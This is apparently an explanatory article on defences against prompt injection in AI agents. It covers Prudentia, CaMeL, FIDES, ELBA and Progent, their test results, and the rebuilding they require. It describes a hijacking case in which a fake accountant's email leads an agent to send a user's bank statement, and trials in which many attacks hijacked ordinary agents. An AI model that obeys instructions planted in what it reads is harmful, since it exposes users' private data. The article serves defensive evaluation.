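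Prudentia reduces prompts partly by letting users endorse data. If an email contains ten tasks, the agent can ask once whether the user trusts the email instead of asking about each action. But if the email is the fake accountant's request for a bank statement and the user carelessly endorses it, the agent will trust the attacker's instructions and can send the statement without asking again.

The AgentDojo results for Prudentia don't measure this danger, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would notice and stop any harmful action that came up for approval. They acknowledge that people grow careless, and leave the design of better prompts to future work. Until someone tests these systems with real, distracted users, the finding of zero successful attacks applies only to actions that don't need approval.

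### Rebuilding agents and apps

Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools, but CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the part of the agent that plans. ELBA requires even more rebuilding, because its guarantee covers the whole system only if developers write all of it in the same language. Companies that already sell agents would have to replace much of their software, and the new product would probably complete fewer tasks.

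App developers would also need to make changes, because an interpreter can label a message correctly only if the messaging app supplies the message's author and the chat's members. A declared action could return these details reliably, whereas a model that reads them from a screenshot can make mistakes or be tricked.

A trial with Prudentia shows how much difference good labels can make. Kolluri and colleagues adapted imitation versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab to label user-written text as untrusted and the sites' own buttons as trusted. Between 15% and 61% of attacks hijacked an ordinary agent, depending on the model and site. None hijacked Prudentia, and it never had to ask for approval. However, the tasks were very simple, such as posting a comment or voting for a post, and the agent didn't need to read any untrusted text to do them.

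Someone would have to add similar labels to every real app. A shop or a calendar service might add them to attract customers who use agents. An encrypted messenger has less reason to, because it would first have to give agents an official way to read its chats.
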